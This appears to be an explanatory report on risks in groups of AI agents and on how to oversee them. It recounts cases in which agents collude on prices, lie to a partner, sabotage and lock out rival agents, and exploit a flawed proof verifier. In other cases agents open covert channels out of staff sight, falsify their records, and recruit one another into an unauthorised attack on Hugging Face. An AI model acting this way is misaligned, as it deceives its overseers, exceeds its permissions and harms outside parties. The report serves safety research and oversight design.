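An agent's perceived authority can have the same effect as a majority. In a third scenario, five agents worked on a patient's treatment one after another. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, prompted to act as a biased senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the prompts of the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken. Even with so few runs, chance is very unlikely to explain this difference.

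### When every agent has the same idea

Agents can act alike without copying each other, and Anthropic describes several cases of this from its experiments. When 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at once, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In several separate runs, agents that could write about anything titled their stories "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group that was free to build anything impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself.

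A shared title is harmless, but the same tendency can overload a system. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and could not coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Repeating a request makes sense for a single agent, but the queue becomes useless to all of them when every agent does it.

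Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake. If they choose independently, one or two of them will typically make it, and all 30 will almost never do so in the same run. If they always choose alike, usually none makes the mistake, but 5% of the time all 30 do. Testing a single agent would give a 5% error rate in both cases.

These examples probably overstate the problem for agents in general, as Anthropic acknowledges, because agents with different histories and models will vary more. The firm's six agents share one model and one prompt, so they are much more like the agents in the experiments.

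### When harm pays

Some groups behave badly because their members do what their owners want. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each with the same wholesale cost and each aiming to maximise its own profit. In such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

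Anthropic counts that as collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it. Sellers with equal costs would also match prices, just above cost, if they competed fiercely. Telling the two apart requires knowing how high the prices were, and Anthropic gives no price levels for the version without messages. The simulated Cournot market is better evidence that agents can soften competition this way, because its two firms tended to divide the market between them even though they could not message each other.

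Huang and colleagues ran a similar pricing game with three sellers who could post messages to each other. They counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at least 50% above cost. Out of five runs per condition, this happened in one with plain instructions, none when the prompt recommended thinking about long-term returns, and three when it also gave the sellers a patient personality. They suggest that patient personalities raise the risk of collusion, but with so few runs, the difference between none and three could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

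In another of their scenarios, three agents needed the same processor, each for a six-hour job and then a four-hour one. There were only 20 cheap hours. An agent that had just finished a job could move another to the front of the queue, and agents A and C did this for each other. When the favour was free, both tended to finish all their work, while B did not. An $80 fee for each favour made the alliance short-lived. Huang and colleagues treat the alliance as a failure, and it was unfair to B. But if all three had taken turns, their first jobs would have used up 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none of them could have afforded the second job at the later price, so no agent would have finished its work. Whether this group behaved badly depends on whether its designer cares more about fairness or finished work.

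Lying is easier to judge. In a scenario with two exploring drones, only one had a map showing how valuable each location was, and it had to pass the values on to its partner. Its instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own second. Over eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one round it reported a location worth 2 as worth 0, and one worth 1 as worth 2. Its partner went to the location worth 1, and the drone with the map took the better one. The lie was consistent with the instructions because the team's total was 3 points either way, but an owner would still not want such an agent passing on information.

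Most of these scenarios had three to ten runs per condition, so they show that a failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Emergence World, a set of agent simulations that a vendor ran in May and September 2026, also has too few runs to show how often failures happen.

### Agents with incompatible orders

In another experiment, Anthropic gave conflicting orders to three agents running on the same model. Each had to translate a shared copy of a Python program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

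With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. For example, an agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

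The models differed more in how the conflict ended. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or did not end within the four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In a typical truce, agents left each other notes of apology, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to decide. But agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so a count of final outcomes understates their use of force. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

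A truce between agents doesn't give the users what they asked for either. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents ended their fighting by holding a contest, which no user had agreed to, to see which language made the program run fastest. The losers gave up their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

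### What better individual training could remove

Sabotage is the easiest of these failures to train away, because it is wrong regardless of who else is present. An agent that finds someone else changing its files should stop and ask, and developers can build training tasks in which this happens. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that newer models are improving. However, training cannot settle which language the agents should use, because only the people who gave the conflicting orders, or someone with authority over them, can decide that.

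The same goes for the lying drone and for the booking agent that never asked which Springfield the user meant. In both cases, a single agent failed in a way that its usual tests do not reveal, so a developer could add roles, partners and private information to its training. Efforts to keep concerns from getting lost when a team divides a job have had mixed results. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of Shen and colleagues' settings but left it unchanged in the third, so they recommend testing teams separately from their underlying models.

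Imitation is harder to deal with, because groups need some of it. Developers could train an agent to ask what evidence a majority has or to ignore a colleague's title, which would have helped in the phone and treatment scenarios. But in the naming game, copying a partner is right, and an agent that refused would lose points and prevent any convention from forming. Designers can more easily protect a group from a committed minority by controlling who may join than by making every member stubborn.

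Training helps least with the problems caused by agents being the same, because it changes every copy of a model in the same way. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its copies still make them together. Developers can train agents to wait a random time before retrying when a queue is full, as computers on a shared network cable do, and this would probably have prevented the 2.4 million requests. But such training only works for situations that somebody has foreseen. For other situations, designers can mix models from different developers so that fewer agents share the same weaknesses.

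Incentive problems are different because the obstacle to fixing them is the agents' owners. A developer could train a selling agent to undercut its rivals whenever prices rise well above cost, but that agent would earn its owner less than one that kept prices high. Unless a rule applied to every seller, owners would have a good reason to buy the second kind, just as the captains in the fishing story had a reason not to turn back.

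## Whether shared communication makes groups of agents safer

Many failures in groups of agents happen through the messages they send each other. Sellers agree on prices in a private channel, a supposed expert talks others into the wrong treatment, or a hasty note steers the whole group away from the answer. These failures don't by themselves show that agents would be safer if they could not communicate.

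Suppose one of the six website agents discovers that it can fool the firm's speed test without making the site faster. If the agents share a message board, the other five may be using the trick within minutes. But one of them may object to it, and the firm's staff can read the whole exchange. Without a board, the trick is more likely to stay with the agent that found it, but everyone else may never learn that the agent is cheating. Agents with a reason to talk may also find a channel the staff don't know about if they have no board.

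People who favour bounded systems would keep channels few and narrow, while others would give agents open channels and watch them. Three cases that came to light between July and September 2026 bear on this choice. Google DeepMind provided the channels in one, and agents at OpenAI made their own in the other two.

### A hundred agents and a faulty verifier

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, began as a study of how a large group of agents collaborates. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026) describe it in detail.

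In one experiment, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple problems to unsolved ones. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library. When the verifier accepted a proof, the system automatically copied it into the library. The agents were told not to cheat and that any attempt would earn no credit, but only the verifier enforced this.

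In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a gap in the verifier's checks that let it pass off a trivial statement as the original conjecture. The system copied the false proof into the library like any other. Agents looking there for good techniques worked out the trick and reused it, and later also spread it by message. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

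The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware agents | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it. Prover-beta audited the library, told three other agents that the proofs were worthless, and stopped work until someone restored order. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with its own test but did not submit the result. It reported the problem to the organisers, posted a public warning and left. Nobody had told the agents to police each other. However, one of them, prover-phi, suspected the organisers were testing their honesty, and agents that suspect a test may behave better than they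 otherwise would.

### Why the objections changed nothing

The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats, but false proofs still closed all 34 problems. One reason was a rule that permanently closed each problem once any agent's solution was accepted. Suppose an honest proof takes an hour and a false one takes a minute. Under this rule, a cheat can close a problem while an honest agent is still working on it, and the honest agent loses both the problem and the work it has already done. Some agents switched to cheating after repeatedly losing problems this way. If every agent could have earned credit for every problem, an honest agent would have lost nothing when another one cheated.

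Agents could also see from the library that cheating went unpunished. One agent that turned to cheating saw that other agents' false proofs had been left in place, and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

The agents could send complaints to an address they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. They could not dispute a solution, remove a false proof from the library or penalise its author themselves. If someone had read an early complaint and halted submissions ten minutes after the first false proof, about 21 of the 34 problems would still have been open, assuming the cheats worked at a steady pace.

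According to The Next Web, Paglieri and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond a faulty verifier. They expect patching to become a race in which cheats are faster and more persistent. They treat the library as a commons in Ostrom's sense, and would add graduated sanctions and a way to settle disputes.

Even so, a sound verifier would have stopped these 34 proofs regardless of the agents' channels, and a different credit rule would have removed much of the pressure on the converts. The case therefore supports several remedies, and it cannot show how much changing the channels alone would have achieved.

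### The German wiki

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a little-visited German wiki for programmers as a message board. Independent researchers working with the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the incident. As Clark describes it, the agents' task involved looking things up on the web, and OpenAI meant them to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to write on the wiki anyway, and used it to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

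The programmer Simon Willison dates the first posts to May 24. A human moderator noticed them on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity surged on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, they started making backup copies. The edits had stopped by June 22, presumably because OpenAI had stepped in, but there was a last burst at the start of July.

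The researchers Clark quotes put the total at about 18,000 posts, and Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) counts 14,591 revisions in an archive that lacks some of the agents' attempted edits.

Lütje also asked whether the wiki helped the agents. The archive contains some trace of how far 510 groups of agents got with their tasks. Groups that coordinated more did not clearly get further, even when the text shows that they had received an answer in advance. Sharing may still have helped, because the archive doesn't show which answers were correct, and it shows only a few agents receiving one early.

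The archive also gives little evidence of how habits spread. Some newcomers first posted without a common way of labelling their posts, then adopted it. Of these, 40.2% had earlier requested other pages that used the label, compared with 31.7% of those that never adopted it. Lütje first interpreted this as agents learning from each other but withdrew the claim because the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which pages they chose to visit.

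More worryingly, Lütje counted 537 revisions in which the agents wrote about their own termination, but none in which they discussed whether they were allowed to do what they were doing.

### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The other channel was the package store at OpenAI where isolated agents found traces of one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was first used as a message board on May 12, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI found that such channels usually began when an agent left a note or file as a memory aid and other agents noticed it. It believes the habit grew out of training in which agents are supposed to work in teams.

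On July 4 the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and then restarted their cybersecurity tests. Newly launched agents were leaving each other messages again within a day, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The first message on what became the main board was a request for help from an agent stuck on its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

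In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents soon found a way to get the answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the research paper about the test, and they believed the scoring program would also check how they got each answer. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how it worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers they already had. The board had spread a false belief to hundreds of agents, much as the "ruled out" file could mislead all six website agents, but in this case the mistake harmed an outside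 company.

The messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that some agents acted as recruiters, persuading others with little remaining computing budget to take part in experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

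METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably would not have. But it is cautious about its findings, because the records were so long that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably.

OpenAI staff saw signs of the board before the attack. In late May, a team noticed agents posting messages, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff also traced a security alert on June 27 to the board and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the stronger safeguards would have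 detected the attack.

### Why so few agents objected

Lütje summarises a contrast that Paglieri and colleagues draw between visible and covert channels. Agents can both cheat and police cheating through a visible channel, but they cannot monitor each other in the same way on a covert one.

OpenAI's cases don't fit this contrast well. Every agent that found the package-store board could read the others' posts, and anyone on the internet could read the wiki, yet the agents protested far less than those in DeepMind's swarm. At least one agent judged the Hugging Face attack malicious and stayed out of it, but Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found no evidence that any agent had tried to report the group or stop it.

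Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, suggests a likely explanation. An agent would rarely have come across the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched ended up there. DeepMind put all 100 of its agents on the same channels, including those that would object to cheating. An official channel may therefore be safer more because honest agents are on it than because it is visible.

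The agents in these cases also ran on different models with different training, and many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. DeepMind's agents had an address for complaints, though nobody monitored it. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap, and three incidents are too few to separate their effects.

### What closing the channels might do

Anderson draws four lessons from the Hugging Face attack and two other incidents:

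- Safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups.
- Agents in the same situation may go wrong together, even if none of them has a harmful goal that it pursues everywhere.
- Rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them.
- Training agents to avoid one failure can encourage another. Agents trained to work in teams may defer to each other too readily, while agents trained to compete may lie or form cartels.

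Anderson reasons that an agent with a modest goal can often reach it alone, while one with an ambitious goal needs helpers and so has more reason to recruit them. If so, deleting the channels that people find would leave the groups that are best at hiding and least likely to give up. The wiki agents' backup copies and the rebuilt board are consistent with this, but the Hugging Face group's only goal was to pass its test, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

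Isolation can also make a group more dangerous. In one of Anderson's other incidents, a hacking group used Anthropic's Claude for a spying campaign by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to separate agents. An agent that sees only its own piece has little reason to refuse. If the agents could have compared tasks, one might have recognised the attack. However, the hackers were very unlikely to provide a channel for this, and Claude agents don't always object when they can communicate. In the remaining incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported, agents running on Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across tests.

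### Whether visible channels with sanctions are safer

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that designers should give agents open channels that people and other agents can audit. They consider the whistleblowing promising but "insufficient without proper institutional scaffolding" (quoted in Clark).

The best reason to think shared communication makes groups of agents safer is that people can investigate a channel they know about. When Hugging Face was attacked, OpenAI needed days to connect the intrusion with its own agents. METR's investigators then spent six days on site and used about $400,000 in computing credits to understand what had happened. A channel designed for auditing could record who wrote each message and when, and keep the record where agents cannot change it. This protection matters because METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified entries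 in them, though only in small tests.

A shared channel only helps if someone reads it and can act on it. In DeepMind's swarm, 62 agents never noticed the false proofs, even though the library was open to all of them. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' board and let the test go on. Openness can also help agents cheat, since they can learn to exploit a flaw from a public warning that explains it. Reporting flaws privately to someone who can halt submissions would avoid this.

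Sanctions are a reasonable addition, since fines restrained the firms in the simulated Cournot market much more than a written ban did. DeepMind's swarm had no sanctions, though, so it is unclear whether they would have worked there. If agents had been able to remove each other's proofs, cheating agents could have used that power against honest rivals.

Rules that agents make for themselves also may not protect anyone else. The agents on OpenAI's board created ways to call for a hold or veto on an action, assigned owners to shared resources, and signed their messages to prevent impersonation. When the agent leading part of the Hugging Face attack asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data, they waited. Another agent, however, gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Arrangements like these help communities manage shared resources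 such as fisheries, but they can also help a group cause harm more effectively.

The proposal is therefore strongest if people set the purpose of the rules and keep the power to enforce them. The claim that visible channels are safer than none has weaker support. According to The Next Web, cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. That may be true, since a single agent with a one-minute trick could have taken most of the 34 problems alone, and other copies of the same model might have found the same flaw. But without the library, prover-theta might equally have used the trick once or twice and moved on. Neither The Next Web nor Clark mentions a comparison run without channels. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely but does not show what the library contributed.

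Known incidents are also a biased sample. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Incident counts omit the channels that stay hidden and the many tests in which isolated agents did their work without incident.

### An experiment that varies the channels

A fair comparison would use the same model, problems and computing budget throughout, with the same harmless flaw planted in the verifier. Researchers would assign groups of agents at random to one of four conditions:

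1. The agents have no way to communicate.
2. They have a board and a library, but nobody watches either.
3. They have a board, a library and a complaint line that someone reads during the run.
4. They have all of these, and whoever reads the complaints can halt submissions, remove false results and suspend agents.

Comparing isolated groups with groups that have an unwatched board would show the effect of communication alone. The last two conditions would show whether it is enough for someone to read complaints or whether that person also needs the power to act on them.

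A safety experiment would need to record several things:

- How many false results the system accepts, and how many genuine ones. A closed group might cheat less only because it achieves less.
- How many agents use the flaw, and whether they found it themselves or learned it from others.
- How long it takes from the first false result to the first complaint, and from there to a halt.
- How often honest agents face false accusations or penalties.
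- How often agents try to open a channel of their own. Researchers could leave a harmless place where agents can write, log everything that happens there and see who uses it.

Each group would count as one observation, however many agents it contained, because its members influence each other. If cheating spread in 50% of groups with open channels and 25% of groups with closed channels, researchers would need about 58 groups per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 agents per group, that means about 5,800 agents per condition. Smaller groups would require fewer agents but might behave differently.

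The researchers should also vary the first-to-submit rule and the share of impossible tasks, since either might matter more than the channels. In some groups, agents could earn credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI lists hard tasks without a safe way to stop among the causes of the Hugging Face attack, and an agent that can honestly report a task as impossible and stop has less reason to look for accomplices.

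The count of unauthorised channels may be the most useful result. Much of the case for open communication depends on the assumption that agents with an official board will not look for another, and none of the three incidents tests that assumption.

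## How people can oversee behaviour nobody predicted

People who watch a group of agents need something more specific to look for than unexpected behaviour, because a firm that builds a group in the hope of useful surprises cannot treat every surprise as a fault. A monitor that flags whatever nobody predicted would flag the website agents' "ruled out" file on the day it appeared, when it was saving them a lot of duplicate work. It would also flag the observation that most evening visitors only want a phone number.

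Suppose a large group does 200 unpredicted things a week, two of them harmful. The monitor flags all 200, but someone still has to find the two harmful ones, and at 15 minutes each the review takes 50 hours. Flagging only the biggest surprises would save time, but it could miss harmful behaviour that is only slightly surprising, and some of the biggest surprises may be useful. Halting the group at every surprise would also stop the useful behaviour it was built to produce.

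### What to check instead of surprise

An overseer can instead compare behaviour with fixed prohibitions, with the results people want, or with a measured baseline.

A fixed prohibition covers something that must never happen. The firm might decide that no customer's name may leave the company and that no agent may connect to another company's systems without permission. These rules apply however an agent comes to break them, so nobody has to predict how it might happen. Prohibitions are weak against harm that builds up from permitted steps, such as making hasty entries in a shared file or matching a competitor's price. Someone also has to think of a harm before prohibiting it.

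Outcome checks let agents use any method as long as the result is good, which is how EinsteinArena's verifier works. They miss side effects that nobody measures. For example, a website might load faster because an agent removed a security check from the payment page. Outcome checks also come too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

The firm records a baseline of how the group normally behaves, including how many messages it sends, how many agents read each file and how often they disagree. A large change from this baseline prompts someone to look. Such a monitor could have detected the burst of messages on OpenAI's package store without analysing their content. However, it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, and the baseline can drift. If engineers reset the baseline every week, message traffic that grows by 3% a week never sets off an alarm set at 5%,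 but more than quadruples in a year. The firm should therefore keep the original baseline too.

An unusual pattern usually justifies only a closer look, not the immediate stop that breaking a prohibition does. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a circuit breaker halts an agent market, the anomaly should go to an analyst, and full operation should resume once the analyst has classified it and, if necessary, contained it. If a false alarm delays only a few agents for ten minutes, the firm can tolerate many false alarms without losing useful unexpected behaviour.

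### Why testing before release falls short

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not have a channel. That makes 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible topologies, and testing one per second would take more than a million years. If the agents are interchangeable, only about 12 million topologies are distinct, and testing those would take 139 days. But agents with different roles or permissions are not interchangeable, and each topology needs many runs because agents act partly at random. The designer can also vary the models, prompts and tasks, which adds more combinations to test.

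A firm can settle on one topology and test that instead of testing every possible one, but its tests can easily miss rare failures. If a group of agents fails in one run in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 test runs will all succeed. The firm would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the result would hold only for the conditions it tested.

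Those conditions change after release, as agents build up files and memories and meet new people and other agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that some breakdowns emerge only after long interaction with the real world. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a case that shows how little a successful trial may prove. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. With better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as chief executive, the business improved substantially in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

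Testing is still worth doing, because it finds the failures that testers can reproduce and provides a baseline for later monitoring.

### Signs that a group has become more capable

A group can gain abilities after release even if none of its members changes. If general ability may first appear in a network, as the patchwork hypothesis holds, overseers need some way to notice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking:

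- the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions of agents can complete
- how quickly new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which might act as lasting "intelligence cores".

A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the group was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

These are signs of power, which may be what the designers wanted. EinsteinArena might well show some of them. These signs are therefore more useful for deciding how closely to watch a group than whether to stop it.

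They are also hard to measure. Showing that no member could do a task alone requires giving each member the same task and budget as the group, a control that many studies of groups leave out. Methods for finding clusters come from research on human social networks, whose members cannot be copied, deleted or replaced by proxies as agents can. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed measures are not yet fully developed in practice, and they give no threshold at which a group should cause alarm.

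### The systemic risk horizon

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, look for signs of instability rather than ability. They define the "emergent systemic risk horizon" as the boundary beyond which a group's behaviour becomes unstable even if every model in it remains aligned. They expect its position to depend on who can influence whom, how far people can follow the agents' reasoning, and how far the agents' goals have drifted apart. They propose four indicators:

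- Contagion velocity is the time an error takes to reach half the agents. (Despite the name, a lower figure means faster spread.)
- Misalignment diffusion is the share of agents that have adopted a risky behaviour.
- The intent-opacity rate is the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the records.
- Goal drift is the difference between the group's original objectives and its behaviour after long interaction.

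The paper's boldest claim is that once a system has crossed the horizon, repairing individual agents or links no longer restores stability. If so, overseers would have to act before that point. But the paper is conceptual and leaves experiments to later work. It gives no values that mark the horizon, so nobody can yet use the paper to tell whether a system has crossed it.

The indicators are more useful than the horizon. The firm could measure contagion velocity by planting a harmless false note in the shared library and timing its spread. Goal drift is much harder to measure, because the firm would need to write down what it wants in a way that makes departures from it measurable. Misalignment diffusion can be measured only if someone has already recognised the risky behaviour.

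### How fast an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, have measured how planted errors spread. They model a group as a network in which each agent reads messages from certain others. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a particular error in round t. In the next round it is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product Π runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. The spread rate β is the probability that an agent with the error passes it to a given reader in one round, and the recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent with the error drops it. The first part of the formula covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers agents that pick it up from at least one agent whose messages they read.

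Xie and colleagues fitted the two rates to runs with different topologies:

| Topology | Spread rate β | Recovery rate δ | Final share of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links within layers | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The decentralised groups had the lowest spread rate, but repeated exposure offset this. An agent has a 37% chance of picking up the error after reading one colleague who has it, and a 90% chance (1 − 0.63⁵) after reading five. Recovery was close to zero in every topology, so the groups hardly corrected themselves.

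The researchers also tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some groups with a reviewer. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began with that agent reached every other agent, but one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other. An overseer with little time should therefore start by checking what the central agent passes on.

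The formula also gives early warning that an error is likely to grow. When few agents have the error, it tends to grow if βρ > δ, where ρ, the network's spectral radius, measures how strongly its connections feed back into each other. For ten agents that all read one another, ρ is 9. In a chain where messages flow only one way, ρ is 0, so the test predicts no growth even though an error at the start can still travel to the end.

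The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but the researchers chose the rates to achieve this, and correctly forecasting a new group would be stronger evidence. They themselves describe the early-warning test as a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk. Agents also have good reason to trust their own instructions, which is where the outdated notice was. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result. Everyday mistakes may therefore spread much less than the planted notice did. (The spread of one error is also a different quantity from the error amplification that Kim and colleagues measured, which concerned failed tasks and extra work.)

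### Finding causes with small experiments

A fast-spreading error tells the firm that something is wrong, but not which feature of the system to change. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose finding out through small, controlled experiments:

1. Choose a risk, such as collusion.
2. Write down the local rules and conditions that might produce it.
3. Run agents under those conditions to see whether it appears, then vary the conditions.
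4. Use the same set-up to test remedies.
5. Compare the results with data from real systems.

They hold that a good explanation must generate the pattern, identify the process behind it and fit evidence from outside the simulation.

In one simulated social network, agents endorsed items in a feed of 48. The researchers hid the number of likes in some versions, let likes build up naturally in others, and set the numbers in advance in the rest. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. They were more likely to choose one of these if it had any likes, but additional likes made no consistent difference. Items far down the feed got almost no endorsements, however popular they appeared. Someone overseeing such a network should therefore pay more attention to the ranking than to the likes.

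The program shuffled the feed before every visit, so a preference for the top of the page would by itself have spread the agents' choices over different items. That preference would produce herding only on a platform that showed everyone a similar order. The results come from the group's own unpublished manuscript, and Pierucci and colleagues report no comparison with a real platform, so their example does not reach their fifth step.

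The method also starts with a risk that someone has already identified, so people cannot use it to detect unexpected behaviour. Once they have noticed such behaviour, they can use the method to explain it and help prevent it from happening again.

### Drawing the feedback loops

Engineers can look for some problems before they run any agents by diagramming the system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) introduces a diagram language for this called Agentology. Its structure diagrams have separate symbols for people, predictable programs and probabilistic programs such as language models. Different lines between the symbols show whether these pass on information, communicate in both directions or coordinate through a shared environment. Process diagrams show the order of events, with a dashed arrow wherever a later event feeds back into an earlier one.

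The dashed arrows matter most, because Darius and colleagues regard feedback as necessary but not sufficient for emergence. A loop with both reinforcing and inhibiting feedback can become stable, while a loop with only one kind is usually unstable. One of their examples is language models that train on web pages written by other models. Quality can hold steady if people correct the pages first, but if programs collect everything, each generation of models learns the last one's errors and adds its own.

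A diagram of the website agents would show a similar loop around the "ruled out" file, with nothing that prompts agents to test an entry again. An engineer who saw this might make entries expire after an hour, or require a second agent to repeat the test.

The diagrams don't measure anything, so they cannot show how strong a loop is or whether it will cause trouble. Darius and colleagues call their approach exploratory and develop it through invented scenarios about power grids and social welfare. A diagram also includes only the channels its author knows about, so a diagram of one of OpenAI's tests would probably have left out the package store.

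### Whether intervention works

Removing one agent helps if it is still spreading the error, especially if it is at the centre of the network. Removal does little once the other agents have adopted the error, since they almost never drop it. Deleting the agent that wrote "ruled out" would leave the file in place. In DeepMind's swarm, removing prover-theta after the system had copied its false proof would have left the trick in the library. The overseer also has to delete the trace and find out who relied on it.

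Xie and colleagues built a tool that does part of this. It splits messages into single claims, records where each one came from and blocks those that contradict confirmed claims. In tests with planted errors, its strictest setting kept the error out of the final result 94% of the time on average. In a separate test where the tool could check claims but not block them, the figure was only 3.1%, compared with 2.2% without any tool. The complaint address in DeepMind's swarm had a similar weakness, because nobody monitored it and so nobody acted on the complaints.

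Intervening early should help too, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues report that the group had built up 1.0 round of affected work when someone intervened at step 2, 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures count the work done before the intervention, so they would rise even if late interventions worked as well as early ones.

Cutting links slows an error down but may not stop it. In any network where messages can travel in a loop, ρ is at least 1. If the rates for decentralised groups (β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025) also held for sparser ones, an error would grow in every such network. Even in a single loop, agents would have to drop errors about 15 times as often before an error could die out. Getting agents to check claims may therefore matter more than cutting links. Bisconti and colleagues add that sparse networks make it harder for a group to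 correct itself.

The evidence on limiting a group's size is indirect. A smaller group can do less damage and has fewer channels to check. But De Marzo and colleagues found that most models have a group size above which agreement becomes very unlikely, so a limit could keep a group small enough that its members all follow the majority.

Growing the system in stages looks more promising. The firm could start with ten agents, measure their normal behaviour, plant a harmless error, remove it and see whether the group recovers. It would double the number of agents only if the results were acceptable. Seven doublings would take it to 1,280 agents. This would also test the claim that repairs stop working beyond some horizon. Bertalanič and Fortuna could predict fairly well how varied the answers of 30 agents would be from groups of up to five, which gives some reason to trust small pilots.

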